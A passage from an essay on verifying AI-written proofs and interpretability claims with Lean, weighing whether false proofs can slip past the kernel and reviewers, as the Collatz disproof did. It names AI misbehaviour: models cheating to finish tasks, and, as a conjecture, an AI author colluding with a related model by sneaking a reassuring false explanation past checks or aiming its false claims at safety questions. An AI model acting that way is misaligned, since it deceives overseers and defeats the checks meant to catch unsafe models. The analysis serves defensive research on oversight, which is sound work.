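This bettor's main reason is that Lean's users can examine a proof in many ways, and exploits tend to be brittle. A false proof may get past the kernel and still behave strangely when someone prints it, traces how Lean built it or converts it to another form. For example, writing out the malformed definition in the Collatz disproof as ordinary source code and reading it back in produces an error before it reaches the kernel, and Lean's interactive viewer also fails to display it. People can automate such tests and run them on every definition in a project. An exploit would have to look normal under all of them, including tests that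 somebody invents after seeing the proof.

The bettor adds that manipulating how Lean reads a file usually takes distinctive commands, which reviewers can often find with a text search. AI-written code has to use those commands too, however strange it looks. Experts can also load the data that Comparator exports into a fresh copy of Lean and study the proof safely. Lean is also finite, and its users collectively understand almost all of it, so a more capable model has only a limited number of new places to hide something.

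Better defences might also settle the matter first, such as a verified kernel, a verified sandbox for Comparator, or enough different kernels that no proof could fool them all. The bettor hopes for this but isn't relying on it. They also admit saying little about mistakes in the trusted theorem statement, and worry about exploits hidden in very large projects, since AI systems can now write a hundred million lines of code.

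The Collatz disproof came close to meeting the conditions. But Kumar wasn't seriously trying to deceive anyone, and according to the first bettor, everyone who reviewed the proof, including Claude, could tell it was a cheat. That supports the case for inspection, although a proof designed to survive review would be a harder test.

The bet also concerns a claim of the kind that experts are most likely to examine. In Rute's discussion, the mathematician Timothy Chow pointed out that checking a claimed proof of a well-known conjecture is much easier than checking some random lemma in a paper, because people already know exactly what the conjecture says. Claims about a neural network's internal parts are more like the random lemma. A disproof of Collatz looks suspicious immediately, but nobody would be surprised to read that a circuit matches its model to within 0.2. A project might also need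 thousands of such claims, and no expert would spend two days on each, so the human curiosity that the bet relies on would mostly be missing. Automatic tests could still run on all of them, so the second bettor's best argument would partly apply.

### When the author resembles the model it explains

If a company has an AI system explain a model, the two may be closely related. They could be copies of each other, successive versions of one product, or models trained on much of the same text.

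An AI system might try to get a reassuring explanation of a related model accepted if it wanted to protect that model or shared its goals. This is a conjecture. In the experiments described above, models cheated to complete their own tasks, and none wrote a false explanation to protect another model.

An AI author related to the model it explains might also miss whatever that model would miss. If both learned from the same text that a certain pattern is harmless, the author could label a dangerous feature as harmless without intending to deceive. This is plausible, but the experiments here don't measure it. Vaid's agents picked up cheating by seeing it, which is a different way for errors to become correlated. Choosing an author from another developer might reduce shared interests, but it would do less about shared blind spots because developers train on much of the same public text.

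The kind of check determines how much either problem matters. In a compact proof, a biased or ignorant explanation can only weaken the bound unless its author finds a flaw in the trusted base. An author that can also change the network has another way around the check, as Murray's altered weights showed. A biased author could mislead an ARC-style estimator directly, because the estimator accepts parts of an explanation without verifying them. The same risk arises when an AI system writes the feature labels or formal definitions that a theorem depends on.

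The calculation at the start of this section also assumed that every false claim has the same chance of getting through. With q at 1%, the checker accepted 5 false claims along with 400 true ones. If those five are random, they will probably concern unimportant details of the network. But an author with a motive would concentrate its attempts on the claims it cared about, so all five could be about whether the model is safe. In both cases, about 99% of the accepted claims would be true.
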